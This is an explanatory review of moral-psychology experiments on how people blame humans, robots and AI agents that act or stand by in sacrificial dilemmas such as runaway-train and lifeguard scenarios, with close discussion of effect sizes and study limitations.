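# How people judge robots and AI agents that intervene or stand by

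## What do researchers measure when people judge a robot's choice?

Research on how people judge machines that intervene or stand by belongs to moral psychology, the study of how people form and express judgments of right and wrong. An agent stands by when it could have changed an outcome and did not. It intervenes when its action changes the outcome, often harming someone. Psychologists have compared how people judge these two choices in humans for decades, but they began studying machines much more recently. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, presented their two online experiments, with a total of 316 participants, as the first to compare people's moral judgments of robots and humans. Researchers have since moved from runaway trains to military strikes, hospital care, cars that share control with a driver, and AI agents that report wrongdoing.

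People blame machines even though reproach means nothing to a machine. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that people seem to direct the same range of anger and blame at machines as at humans. Interpreting a given answer is harder, because researchers ask several questions and compare the answers in several ways.

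### The trolley problem and omission bias

Most of the early experiments use some version of the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot posed in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later named and developed. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. Someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In a common variant, the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a bridge into the trolley's path. Psychologists call such stories sacrificial dilemmas. They usually label the sacrifice "utilitarian", because it gives the best total outcome, and the refusal "deontological", because it respects a rule against killing.

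People tend to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency known as omission bias. Early evidence came from parents, who thought it less immoral to risk a child's death from flu by not vaccinating than to risk death from the vaccine's side effects. Critics objected that vaccination was too complicated a case to support a general claim, and in 1991 Spranca, Minsk and Baron used simpler stories. In one, John, a good club player, is about to meet the tennis star Ivan Lendl in a tournament final. At dinner the night before, John knows that the house salad dressing contains cayenne pepper, to which Ivan is allergic. In one version John recommends the dressing. In the other, Ivan orders it unprompted and John says nothing. John's intention and Ivan's resulting stomach ache are the same in both versions.

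The original participants read all the versions side by side, so the contrast itself might have prompted the difference in their answers. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated the experiment with 313 Americans, gave each person only one ending per story, and still found the bias. Participants rated harm through action as more immoral than harm through inaction by a little under half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average). They also thought that an agent who acted had done more to cause the harm and had intended it more. Part of omission bias may therefore come from what people infer about cause and intention rather than from a dislike of action itself.

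The wider literature gives a similar but less certain estimate. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for people's own decisions. The analysis found some evidence that journals had favored positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for this. It also found tentative evidence that the bias depends on whether the agent's role carries responsibility for the outcome, which matters because the robots in these stories nearly always have a job.

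Trolley stories don't cleanly test omission bias, because more people die if no one acts at the switch, so any reluctance to act conflicts with saving more people. In the story of John and Ivan, by contrast, Ivan suffers equally whether John speaks or keeps quiet. *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas* lists another limitation of its own trolley-type scenarios, which is that the life-saving choice is always an action. A participant who rejects that choice may be following a rule against harm or may simply prefer inaction, and stories of this type cannot show which.

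Claims about what people want from robots can be ambiguous in the same way. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, a series of eight experiments with 3,752 participants, used a rescue story in which doing nothing was not an option. Participants judged a robot more favorably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people at fault for the accident. Expecting a robot to act is therefore different from expecting it to save as many people as possible.

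### One story in four versions

The standard tool is the vignette experiment, in which people read a short story and judge the agent in it. Researchers vary whether the agent is a human or a machine and whether it acts or stands by, which gives four versions of the story. This is called a 2×2 design. Each participant normally reads only one version. Because the versions are assigned at random, a reliable difference between the groups' average answers must come from the words that the researchers changed.

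In Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, 633 online participants read about a runaway train in a mine, one paragraph at a time, with pictures of the agent. The study used four agents (a stationary AI, a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot and a human) and two phrasings of the dilemma. The final paragraph revealed whether the agent had switched the train. Participants then chose between "morally wrong" and "not morally wrong" and explained their answer in their own words. Next they rated blame on a slider from "None at all" to "The most blame possible" and explained that rating too. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* also varies whether the agent is human or AI and whether it acts, in both the trolley and the footbridge story.

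Even with random assignment, participants may imagine different machines. The first studies described only an "advanced state-of-the-art" repair robot, and readers had to imagine the rest. About 30% of participants in the earlier studies dismissed the idea of an artificial moral agent outright, according to Malle and Scheutz, so the average blame for "a robot" can change depending on how researchers treat their answers.

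### Permissible, wrong and blameworthy

"Moral judgment" covers several responses. Malle's review *Moral Judgments* (2021) sorts them by what people are judging and what information they use. Three of its categories matter for the robot studies.

A norm judgment is about what an agent should or may do, and is made before the agent chooses. Small changes in wording matter. "Should the robot switch the train?" sets a stricter standard than "May the robot switch the train?", and survey respondents do not treat "permissible" and "not forbidden" as equivalent, although logicians do. Some researchers instead ask "Would you do it?", which measures what people imagine they would do themselves and produces a different pattern of answers.

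When people judge an act wrong, they are evaluating something the agent has already chosen to do, and they typically see it as an intentional violation. Malle drew 100 uses of "morally wrong" at random from a large collection of American English and found only one that arguably described something unintentional. The judgment also depends on the agent's reasons. It is wrong for a father to hurt his daughter, but not if he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot.

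Blame is directed at the agent, and it comes in degrees. People decide how much to blame an agent by considering what it caused, whether it meant to, and what its reasons were. If the harm was unintended, they ask whether the agent could and should have prevented it, so they can blame someone for an oversight that they would hesitate to call morally wrong. In *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) review evidence that the agent's state of mind carries different weight in judgments of wrongness, blame and punishment. According to Malle and Robbins in *Modern Moral Psychology*, people state norms to teach or persuade, whereas they blame to criticize someone and regulate a relationship.

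These differences explain how a choice can be permissible and still attract blame. In the 2015 experiments, participants generally regarded the sacrifice as permissible for a human, yet they blamed humans more for making it than for doing nothing. Permissibility is a threshold that both options can meet, but blame comes in degrees, and people may blame an agent more for causing one death than for failing to prevent several. Similarly, neighbors may think badly of a landlord who evicts a tenant in midwinter, even if he has the right to do it.

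The figures for wrongness support the same conclusion. Malle reports that 65% of the participants who judged the switch in advance called it permissible. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% of those who learned that the agent had switched should have called it wrong, but 49% did. Only 15% called not switching wrong. Researchers therefore cannot infer one answer from the other. Because different people answered the two questions, however, the figures cannot show that any one person would permit the act beforehand and condemn it afterwards.

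Researchers disagree about how distinct the three judgments are. Malle cites three studies that found little difference between ratings of permissibility, wrongness and blame. He replies that those studies asked every question after the act and on rating scales, which may have led people to treat "permissible" as another word for "not wrong". That is plausible, but he led the first robot experiments and so has a stake in the question, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet run the comprehensive comparison that would settle it. If he is right, the permissibility ratings in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* may be a poor measure of what people wanted the agent to do beforehand, because participants gave them after learning what the agent had done.

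### Four claims that sound alike

Reports of these experiments often run together four different claims:

- People expect a machine to act more strongly than they expect a human to act.
- People blame a machine for standing by more than they blame a human for standing by.
- People blame a machine more for standing by than for acting.
- The gap in blame between acting and standing by differs between machines and humans.

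Only norm judgments can support the claim about expectation. The other three claims are about blame, and each needs a different comparison among the four versions of the story. For example, suppose participants rate blame on a scale from 0 to 100. The first two columns below show invented average ratings, and the last column changes only the robot's scores.

| Invented blame scores | Human | Robot | Robot, changed scores |
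|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Standing by | 35 | 55 | 50 |
| Gap (acting minus standing by) | +15 | −10 | 0 |
| Interaction (human gap minus robot gap) | | 25 | 15 |

With the original scores, the human gets 15 points more for acting than for standing by, and the robot gets 10 points less. The difference between the two gaps is 15 − (−10) = 25. Statisticians call this an interaction effect because the effect of one factor, the choice, depends on another, the kind of agent. Comparing the agents first gives the same figure. The robot gets 20 points more than the human for standing by and 5 points less for acting, a difference of 20 − (−5) = 25. All three claims about blame are true of these numbers.

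If the robot instead gets a blame rating of 50 for either choice, people still blame it more than the human for standing by (50 against 35). The gap between the ratings for acting and standing by also still differs, at 15 points for the human and 0 for the robot. But people no longer blame the robot more for standing by than for acting.

The two remaining claims are also independent of each other. If the robot scored 30 for both choices, the interaction would still be 15, but people would blame the robot less than the human for standing by. If the robot scored 70 for acting and 55 for standing by, its gap would match the human's, so there would be no interaction, but it would still score 20 points higher than the human for standing by.

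This arithmetic does not show whether people expected the robot to act. Expectation and blame do not always vary together. Malle's review cites later dilemma studies in which people blamed human and machine agents differently, although their judgments of what the agent should do did not differ.

Real averages also vary by chance, so researchers have to test each comparison separately. A statistically significant interaction indicates that the two gaps probably differ, but not whether the robot scored higher for acting or for standing by. Researchers must compare those two scores directly to find out. Interactions are also estimated less precisely than simple differences, because they combine the error of four averages instead of two. With equally large groups and equally varied answers, the margin of error is about 1.4 times as wide.

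Published descriptions of the same work differ. In the abstract of their 2015 paper, Malle and colleagues reported that people expected robots more strongly than humans to make the sacrifice, and blamed robots more than humans for not making it. Malle and Scheutz's follow-up summarized that work as showing a stronger pattern, which they named the moral human–robot asymmetry: people blame robots more for inaction than for action, and do the reverse with humans. Other writers can use "human–robot asymmetry" more loosely, for any difference between robots and humans in the gap between blame for action and blame for inaction. If people give a robot a blame score of 50 for either choice but blame a human more for acting, the results show the asymmetry only in the loose sense.

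## Do people blame a robot more than a human for doing nothing?

The claim that people blame robots for inaction goes back to the 2015 experiments by Malle, Scheutz and colleagues. Malle and Scheutz later wrote that people blamed the robot more for standing by than for acting, but *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* says the robot got almost as much blame for refraining as for acting. The average ratings from 2015 fit the second summary better.

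### The runaway train in the mine

In the story, a repairman inspecting the rail system in a coal mine notices four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train stays on its track, it will crash into a wall and kill all four. He can switch it onto a side rail, where it will slow down but kill a miner who is using a noisy power tool and wearing a headset. In the other version, a repair robot faces the same choice. Scheutz and Malle explain in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* that they chose a mine because readers could picture it more easily than the usual trolley, and because a robot could plausibly do the repairman's job.

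The researchers asked whether switching the train was permissible before participants learned what the agent had decided. They asked about wrongness and blame afterwards.

The answers about permissibility only weakly support the claim that people expect more of a robot. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) reanalyzed the answers of 127 people from the first experiment. Of those who read about the robot, 73.5% called switching permissible, compared with 65.4% of those who read about the human. This gap could easily be chance. If people held both agents to the same standard, about 36 in 100 such experiments would produce a gap at least as large (p = .36). Komatsu and colleagues add that in later American replications the norms for humans and robots were indistinguishable. The question also covered only what the agent was allowed to do.

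The answers about wrongness differed much more. Participants in the second experiment condemned the human more often for switching (49%) than for failing to switch (15%), but they condemned the robot more often for failing to switch (30%) than for switching (13%).

Scheutz and Malle found that participants still blamed both the human and the robot more for switching the train than for leaving it alone. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the human an average of 60 for switching and 12 for standing by, and gave the robot 40 for switching and 29 for standing by. The robot therefore got 17 points more blame than the human for standing by. The gap between switching and standing by was 48 points for the human and 11 for the robot, a difference of 37 points.

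The 2015 ratings support two of the four claims set out earlier. People blamed the robot more than the human for inaction, and the gap in blame between acting and standing by differed for the robot and the human. The ratings contradict the claim that people blamed the robot more for standing by than for acting. The 2015 answers about wrongness did show that full reversal, but Malle and Scheutz report that their later studies usually showed no such pattern for wrongness, or only a weak one.

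### Does it matter what the robot looks like?

Participants in the 2015 study had to imagine the robot, so Malle and Scheutz worked with designers to add drawings to the story for their 2016 paper. They compared the human repairman with a stationary AI, a mechanical robot and a humanoid robot. The stories about the two robots had the same text and differed only in the drawing.

In the first of three experiments, with 633 participants, the plainest wording of the story produced the predicted result: the difference in blame between switching the train and not switching it depended on whether the agent was a human or a mechanical robot (interaction p = .014). People gave the human 47.9 points of blame for switching and 27.8 for not switching. They gave the robot 24.0 for switching and 31.4 for not switching. This time the robot did receive more blame for not switching, but only by 7.4 points,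 and Malle and Scheutz report no separate test of that difference.

Most of the interaction came from the blame ratings for acting. The mechanical robot got only 3.6 points more blame than the human for standing by, but almost 24 points less for switching the train. The averages suggest that people were lenient toward a robot that killed one miner to save four. Someone who read only the conclusion might think people were angry at a passive robot.

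Participants blamed the humanoid robot 10.3 points less for standing by than for acting. This was the same pattern as for humans, and the AI's ratings followed it too. Malle and Scheutz tentatively concluded that people find the sacrifice more acceptable in a robot than in a human only if the robot looks mechanical. They had no ready explanation for the AI result, since the AI looked less human than either robot.

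The evidence for an effect of appearance is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Malle and Scheutz found a reliable difference between the mechanical robot and the human but not between the humanoid and the human, which does not show that the two robots differed from each other. When they compared the robots directly, the difference was not statistically significant (p = .11). They assigned only about 20 people to each combination of agent, choice, wording and picture format, so they could have missed even a fairly large difference.

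The second, larger experiment, with 941 participants, did not reproduce the result. People blamed every agent, including the mechanical robot, more for acting than for standing by. The gap was 18.1 points for the human and 13.4 for the robot, a small difference in the predicted direction that was not significant. Malle and Scheutz called this a failure to replicate and published it alongside the other two experiments.

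In the third experiment, which had 423 participants, the agent could not switch the train but could slow it down by opening a chute that dropped a heavy cart onto the tracks. Participants who read the story without a picture gave the human an average of 53.0 points of blame for opening the chute and 22.3 for not opening it, while they gave the robot an average of 26.4 for either choice. Malle and Scheutz report a p-value of .031 for this interaction between agent and choice, but that appears to be the one-sided value, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided value is about .06.

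Other participants saw a picture as well. They blamed the human more for acting than for standing by (49.9 against 32.2) and the mechanical robot slightly more for standing by than for acting (38.7 against 33.6), but the difference between these two patterns again fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .08). Ratings of the humanoid and the AI were again close to the human pattern. Together, the three experiments moderately support the claim that the gap in blame between acting and standing by differs for a human and a mechanical-looking robot. They do not establish that people blame such a robot more for standing by than for acting, because participants did so by only a few points in two experiments and did the opposite in the largest.

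Participants also rated how much they would trust the agent and rely on it in a dangerous task, how intelligent it seemed, and how much its co-workers liked it. In the first experiment, they rated agents that switched the train more favorably than agents that did not. This was true even of the human, whom they blamed more for switching. High blame for an intervention therefore doesn't show that people wanted the agent to stand by or would rather work with one that did.

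### Naming the track or naming the victim

Malle and Scheutz varied the wording because earlier studies in their laboratory had suggested that the asymmetry disappears when the story stresses the plight of the people who may die. In the first 2016 experiment, half of the participants read that the agent had to decide whether to "switch the train onto the side rail", and the other half read "direct the train toward the single miner". Both phrases describe the same action, but only the second mentions the victim.

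With the wording about the side rail, people's blame for the human and the mechanical robot followed opposite patterns. With the wording about the miner, this asymmetry disappeared, as expected, and the gap in blame between acting and standing by no longer depended on which agent people were judging. The second experiment could not confirm this because the asymmetry appeared under neither wording.

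In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle describe a related experiment with 199 participants. They rewrote the mining story so that the single miner's death became the means of saving the others, because hitting him would slow the train. The 2015 story was meant to present his death as a side effect of redirecting the train. Many people who accept a death as a side effect object to using someone's death as a means, which is one reason they judge the action in the footbridge dilemma more harshly than the one in the switch dilemma.

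In this version, participants judged the human and the robot similarly. Overall, 36% said it was wrong to direct the train at the miner, and 16% said it was wrong not to. Average blame was 41.6 for acting and 21.5 for standing by, whether the agent was a human or a robot. Scheutz and Malle suggest that people apply the same standards to humans and robots when an agent uses one person's death to save others.

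But Scheutz and Malle had changed more than the role of the miner's death. Participants read that the agent directed the train "toward the single miner", wording that had already removed the asymmetry when the causal story stayed the same. The new text also stressed that the four miners could be saved, which Scheutz and Malle acknowledge might have affected the answers. They also acknowledge that readers of the 2015 story could have seen the death as either a means or a side effect. Their experiment shows that the asymmetry depends on how the story is told, but not which change removed it.

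The same experiment shows that comparison can affect people's standards. After judging one agent, each participant judged the other in the same situation. Of those who judged the human first, 14% called his failure to act wrong, compared with 35% of those who had first judged a robot that also stood by. Scheutz and Malle speculate that people may see passivity as normal for a machine and then expect a human to do better. If so, people who think about a robot and a human together may condemn the human's inaction more, reversing the usual asymmetry. The groups were small, and Scheutz and Malle proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs to be tested separately.

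### The United States and Japan

All the experiments so far used American participants. Komatsu and colleagues wanted to know whether the results would hold in Japan. They expected norms to differ between the countries more than blame would, because norms come from a community's traditions, while blame depends more on judgments of cause and intention, which people seem to make in similar ways in different cultures.

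Earlier research had found the Japanese somewhat more reluctant than Americans to sacrifice one person for several, and had linked this to lower "relational mobility", meaning that people tend to keep the same relationships for life. Sacrificing someone is harder to accept in such a society. A robot has no lifelong relationships to damage, so Komatsu and colleagues predicted that Japanese participants would more readily permit a robot than a human to sacrifice one person. They predicted no such difference for Americans.

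In their first experiment, 503 Japanese adults gave usable answers about the runaway train. Of these, 64.7% said it was permissible for the robot to divert the train, and 54.8% said the same of the human. This time the difference was statistically significant (p = .03), although it was only slightly larger in percentage points than the difference among Americans in 2015.

Komatsu and colleagues excluded from their blame analysis 39 participants whose written explanations rejected the robot as a target of moral judgment, for example by calling it just a machine or blaming its designers. The remaining participants blamed the robot and the human about equally for switching the train (36.3 and 38.3), but blamed the robot more for leaving it alone (30.4 and 22.0). The difference for inaction was significant (d = 0.30 standard deviations). The interaction, which tests whether the gap between robot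 and human depended on the decision, was smaller and just missed significance (d = 0.18, p = .06).

The second experiment tested people in both countries at the same time, using the chute. A worker standing behind the cart would fall through with it and die, which makes the sacrifice more graphic. After exclusions, Komatsu and colleagues analyzed the moral judgments of 712 Japanese students and 422 American online workers.

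As predicted, the norms differed. Japanese participants were more willing to let the robot open the chute (50.6%) than the human (39.7%), while Americans made almost no distinction (54.8% for the robot and 56.8% for the human). The Japanese answers, but not the American ones, give some support to the claim that people more strongly expect a robot to act than a human, although that support is limited because the question was about permission.

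Blame followed the earlier Japanese pattern. Across the two countries, people blamed the human and the robot almost equally for opening the chute (41.2 and 42.4). For not opening it, they blamed the robot more than the human (23.7 and 14.3), a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. The interaction between agent and action was significant but small (d = 0.15, p = .02). People still blamed the robot far more for acting than for standing by, so this experiment, like the one in 2015, contradicts the claim that people judge a robot's inaction more harshly than its action.

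Komatsu and colleagues found no sign that the asymmetry differed between the two countries, and they attribute it to something more general than culture, which goes a little further than their results allow. The difference in blame for inaction was 0.42 standard deviations in Japan and 0.24 in the United States. The American difference was not significant on its own, partly because the sample was about 40% smaller. The groups also differed in age. The Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21, and the Americans were nearly 16 years older on average. An earlier Japanese study by Komatsu did not find the asymmetry, although its methods differed.

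The difference was larger among participants who had said that opening the chute was permissible and then learned that the agent had not done it. They blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human, or 0.53 standard deviations, and the effect was about the same size in both countries. Komatsu and colleagues regard this group as the best test because its members were most likely to see inaction as a failure. But they ran this analysis to check a result that had come out weaker than expected. It also selected participants by their earlier answers about either the robot or the human, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

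This experiment also bears on the 2016 drawings. Participants who had read about the robot looked at pictures of six robots and chose the one closest to what they had imagined. Japanese participants chose machine-like robots more often than Americans did, but the choice was unrelated to how much participants blamed the robot. This is only mild evidence against the idea that a mechanical look changes how people judge a robot, because participants were remembering a robot they had imagined rather than seeing one.

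### How large is the difference, and where does it come from?

The table below compares the experiments' average blame ratings, on a scale of 0 to 100. The 2016 rows cover the mechanical robot or, where there was no picture, the robot described in words. A positive number in the first two columns means people blamed the robot more than the human. A negative number in the third column means they blamed the robot more for standing by than for acting.

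| Experiment | Robot minus human, standing by | Robot minus human, acting | Robot's gap (acting minus standing by) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, 2015 | +17 | −20 | +11 | 37 |
| Malle and Scheutz, first experiment, side-rail wording | +3.6 | −23.9 | −7.4 | 27.5 |
| Second experiment | not given | not given | +13.4 | 4.7 |
| Third experiment, text only | +4.1 | −26.6 | 0 | 30.7 |
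| Third experiment, with picture | +6.5 | −16.3 | −5.1 | 22.8 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, first experiment | +8.4 | −2.0 | +5.9 | 10.4 |
| Second experiment, both countries | +9.4 | +1.2 | +18.7 | 8.2 |

Wherever averages are available, people blamed the robot more than the human for standing by, though often by only a few points. The interaction also always has the same sign, but the robot's own gap is negative in two rows, zero in one and positive in the other four. The evidence therefore favors the looser meaning of "human–robot asymmetry", a difference between the two gaps, over the stronger claim that people reverse their judgment when the agent is a robot. Malle and Scheutz co-wrote every study in the table, so agreement among the rows is not independent confirmation.

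The broadest estimate of the interaction that Komatsu and colleagues cite is 0.25 standard deviations, an average from earlier work by Scheutz and Malle across a series of studies with more than 3,000 American participants in total. In those studies, blame for the human and the robot differed only when the agent stood by.

Malle gave larger figures in his 2019 lecture slides, *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines*, which include preliminary results from a longer series of mining experiments. The interaction was 0.32, and the difference in blame for inaction was 0.60 or more. He also described people's norms for humans and robots as very similar, which again counts against the claim that people expect more of a robot. According to Brown University's list of Malle's publications, the seven researchers credited on the slides later published *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic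 moral dilemma* in *Cognition* in 2025.

The effect sizes for the interaction and for inaction are on different scales, so they are easy to misread. In the experiments by Komatsu and colleagues, the published interaction effect is close to half the difference between the human-robot gap for action and the gap for inaction, divided by the standard deviation. If people treat the agents alike when they act and differently when they stand by, the interaction effect will be only about half the inaction effect. Malle's 0.32 and 0.60 could therefore describe the same result. If answers are spread as widely as in the two-country study, a difference of 0.30 is 8 or 9 points out of 100, and 0.60 is about 17.

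The table also shows that the interaction in 2016 came mainly from people blaming the robot less for acting, but in 2021 it came almost entirely from people blaming it more for standing by. This difference may be partly due to how the researchers handled participants who thought that blaming a robot made no sense. In the first 2016 experiment, 35.5% of participants rejected the artificial agents as targets of blame, often by setting the slider to zero. Malle and Scheutz kept these people in their main averages, which lowered the robot's scores for both choices, while Komatsu and colleagues left such participants out.

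To see roughly how much this could matter, suppose that 35% of the people who judged the mechanical robot in that experiment had answered zero. The average among the rest would then have been about 48 for standing by and 37 for acting, instead of 31.4 and 24.0. The robot would have received 20 points more blame than the human for inaction instead of 3.6, and only 11 points less for action instead of 24. Not everyone who rejected the robot gave it a zero, so the real change must have been smaller, but in the same direction. Malle and Scheutz found that the interaction stayed about the same when they removed these participants.

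Including the zero blame ratings combines people who think the robot did nothing blameworthy with people who think no robot can be blamed. Excluding these ratings removes people only from the robot groups, so the groups being compared are no longer purely random. In the second 2016 experiment, participants also rejected the artificial agents as targets of blame more often when the agent had stood by than when it had acted, so exclusion can remove a larger share of the group that read about inaction. In the experiments by Komatsu and colleagues, the added blame for a passive robot was found only among participants who accepted that a robot can deserve blame, who made up about 84% of those who read about a robot in the first Japanese sample and 75% in the American one.

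## When does the difference disappear or reverse?

The claim that people blame a passive robot more than a passive human needs support from laboratories other than Malle and Scheutz's. Researchers in China, Finland, Bulgaria and Switzerland have compared how people judge humans and machines in other stories. Some found no difference, some found that people judged the machine more harshly whatever it did, and some found that people judged it more leniently. In one experiment, people approved more when an eerie-looking robot refused to sacrifice anyone than when other agents did. But several of these experiments had no version in which the machine stood by, so they cannot test the claim directly.

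### The switch and the footbridge

Zhang and colleagues began *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* with the trolley problem. They told 195 students at a Chinese university about a "railway worker" or an "artificial intelligence program" that could redirect a trolley from five people toward one. The students blamed the AI more whichever option it chose. On a 100-point scale, the AI's average blame was 46.3 for redirecting the trolley and 41.6 for leaving it alone, compared with 31.4 and 31.9 for the worker. The difference between the agents was statistically significant (p = .001) and did not depend on the choice (p = .50). The students also rated the AI's behavior as less moral, though not as more wrong or less permissible. Zhang and colleagues concluded that people are averse to AI making life-and-death decisions at all.

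This result conflicts with the mining studies less than it seems to. In the story, the agent did or did not "direct the trolley toward the single person", which is close to the wording that removed the asymmetry when Malle and Scheutz tried it in 2016. The machine was also a program without a body, and in 2016 people's ratings of a stationary AI had followed the same pattern as their ratings of humans. The experiment was also small. Judging by the published standard errors, the margin of error for the interaction is about 15 points, which is narrow enough to rule out the 37-point interaction from 2015 but not the 8-point one that Komatsu and colleagues found in Japan and the United States.

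In the second experiment, 194 students read the footbridge version. This time they gave more blame for pushing someone off the bridge (53.2 points) than for not pushing (38.1), and they blamed the AI and the human about equally (p = .94).

Zhang and colleagues explain the contrast with dual-process theory, which holds that quick emotional reactions compete with slower reasoning in moral judgment. Pushing someone to their death provokes strong emotion, so people focus on the act and pay little attention to who did it. Operating a switch provokes less emotion, so people can consider whether an AI should be making the decision. But the experiments measured neither emotion nor reasoning, and the researchers call their explanation speculation. Participants may instead have ignored the description of the agent because they couldn't picture a computer program pushing anyone off a bridge.

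In the third experiment, 236 students read both stories. Overall, they blamed the AI no more than the human (p = .98). They did rate the AI's behavior in the trolley story as less permissible (50.0 against 58.6 for the human), but the first experiment had found no difference in permissibility. Students judged the AI more harshly in the trolley story in both experiments, but on different questions, so it is not quite accurate to call the results consistent, as Zhang and colleagues do.

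In *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas* (2023), Chu and Liu asked about norms and judgments in separate studies. Participants in the first study said what a human or a robot should do, and participants in the second judged decisions the agents had made. In the trolley story, people applied similar norms to both agents and favored the sacrifice. In the footbridge story, more people thought a robot should act than thought a human should. People therefore did expect more of a robot, but only in the story where Zhang and colleagues found no difference in judgment.

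Chu and Liu also found that, for both agents and in both stories, people judged a decision more moral if it was the one they more strongly required. But in the mine dilemma, people blamed the human more for a sacrifice that most of them had permitted. The results may differ partly because Chu and Liu asked how moral the decision was rather than how much blame the agent deserved.

An earlier Bulgarian experiment hints at the same difference in norms. In 2015, Hristova and Grinberg, in *Should Robots Kill?*, asked 159 people what an agent at a metal plant should do about a runaway trolley. The agent was a man, a humanoid robot that "perceives, thinks, feels and makes decisions like a human", or an automated control system. In one version, the agent could save five workers only by dropping a sixth onto the rails so that his body stopped the trolley. 57% said that the man should do it, compared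 with 73% for each of the machines. In another version, a falling container would stop the trolley, and the worker on top of it would die as a side effect. The figures were then 81% for the man, 84% for the robot and 86% for the system. The type of agent had no statistically reliable effect.

All the participants then learned that the agent had made the sacrifice, and they blamed the humanoid robot less than the man or the automated system. A related study, *Should Moral Decisions be Different for Human and Artificial Cognitive Agents?*, included versions in which the agent did nothing. Participants again blamed the humanoid robot less for its choices than they blamed the human. This counts against a general tendency to blame passive machines more, at least when the machine has a mind like a person's.

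### Rescues in which the robot has to act

In trolley stories, acting also saves the most lives, so they cannot show which of the two people want from robots. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, by Sundvall, Laakasuo and colleagues, avoids this problem with a rescue story in which both options are actions. Two drunk motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into the water. A human or robot lifeguard has time to save either the fisherman or the pair. Seven of the paper's eight studies compared human and robot lifeguards, and the other was a public survey about the robot alone.

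In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers rated their approval of the lifeguard's decision on a seven-point scale. They approved of the robot about one point more when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the pair. For the human, the difference was 0.3 points and could easily have been due to chance. The survey, on the website of Finland's public broadcaster, drew about 19,000 answers to each question. Respondents gave the robot an average of 6.3 for saving the fisherman and 2.9 for saving the drunk pair. When a motor failure had caused the crash instead, the averages were 4.9 and 5.1, so respondents rated the robot about the same whether it saved one innocent person or two.

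Sundvall and colleagues then varied which party was drunk, in one experiment with 912 English speakers and another with 811 Czechs. In both, the gap between human and robot was widest when the lifeguard saved one drunk fisherman and left two sober motorboaters, a choice people rated about 0.7 points less acceptable for an android than for a human. When the two motorboaters were drunk instead, as in the original story, English speakers rated saving them equally acceptable for both lifeguards, and Czechs judged the android only slightly more harshly. In a final experiment with 915 people, either everyone was at fault or no one was. Participants judged the android about half a point more harshly than the human for saving one person, but judged both lifeguards alike for saving two.

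Sundvall and colleagues concluded that people judge a robot more harshly than a human mainly when it violates the moral standard that stands out most in the situation. Across the experiments, people rated the robot 0.29 standard deviations below the human for saving the guilty party. For saving the innocent party, the difference was 0.06 and not statistically significant.

This idea could explain the mining results without any special rule about inaction. If letting four miners die looks like the obvious failure, people may hold it against a robot more than against a human. But it is hard to know beforehand which standard will stand out. Sundvall and colleagues expected that, in their final experiment, people would most dislike the android's saving one drunk man instead of two, but people disliked its saving one sober man instead of two even more. The idea also fits one of the mining results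 poorly. People blamed the human repairman most for killing the single miner, so killing seems to have been the violation that stood out, yet they blamed the robot less than the man for it.

### Robots that look almost human

The mining studies suggested that people judge a humanoid robot much as they judge a human, but researchers in Helsinki found that looking human can count against a robot. They started from the uncanny valley, the unease that people feel at a figure that looks almost, but not quite, human. In *Moral Uncanny Valley*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021) showed participants a set of sacrificial dilemmas beside one of four faces: a man, Honda's plainly mechanical robot Asimo, the android Sonny from the film *I, Robot*, or a blend of Sonny with a human face. Participants learned what the agent had decided and rated how moral the decision was.

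In experiments with 150 visitors to a Finnish library and 398 online workers, people rated the decisions of the two eerie robots as less moral than those of the man and Asimo (p = .02 and p = .003). In the larger experiment, this difference did not depend on whether the agent made the sacrifice or refused. Laakasuo and colleagues infer that people accept moral decisions from a robot that clearly looks like a robot. But their main test compared the eerie robots with Asimo and the man as a pair, so it does not establish that people treated Asimo and the man alike.

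The rescue experiments support this, but they also suggest that appearance is not the only cue. Sundvall and colleagues found that 186 participants judged an android with a humanlike mind more harshly than a human for saving the drunk pair, but did not judge a floating drone that followed its programming more harshly. When the researchers swapped the descriptions, so that the drone had the humanlike mind and the android followed its programming, another 266 people judged both robots more harshly than the human. Either a humanlike body or a humanlike mind seemed to be enough to make people harsher.

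The follow-up, *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023), found the clearest reversal of the mining results. In its first experiment, 624 online participants saw a full-body photograph of a man or one of four robots. They rated the sacrifice as less moral when one of the two creepiest robots made it than when the man or a pleasanter robot did. But they rated refusing to make the sacrifice as more moral when one of the creepy robots refused.

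The researchers had not predicted the extra approval, and it came largely from one robot, which was only the second creepiest. A second experiment, with 221 people in Finland and computer-generated faces, found no effect of appearance. The researchers had expected this because earlier work had shown that those images do not reliably make people uneasy. Even so, the evidence for the reversal comes from a single experiment.

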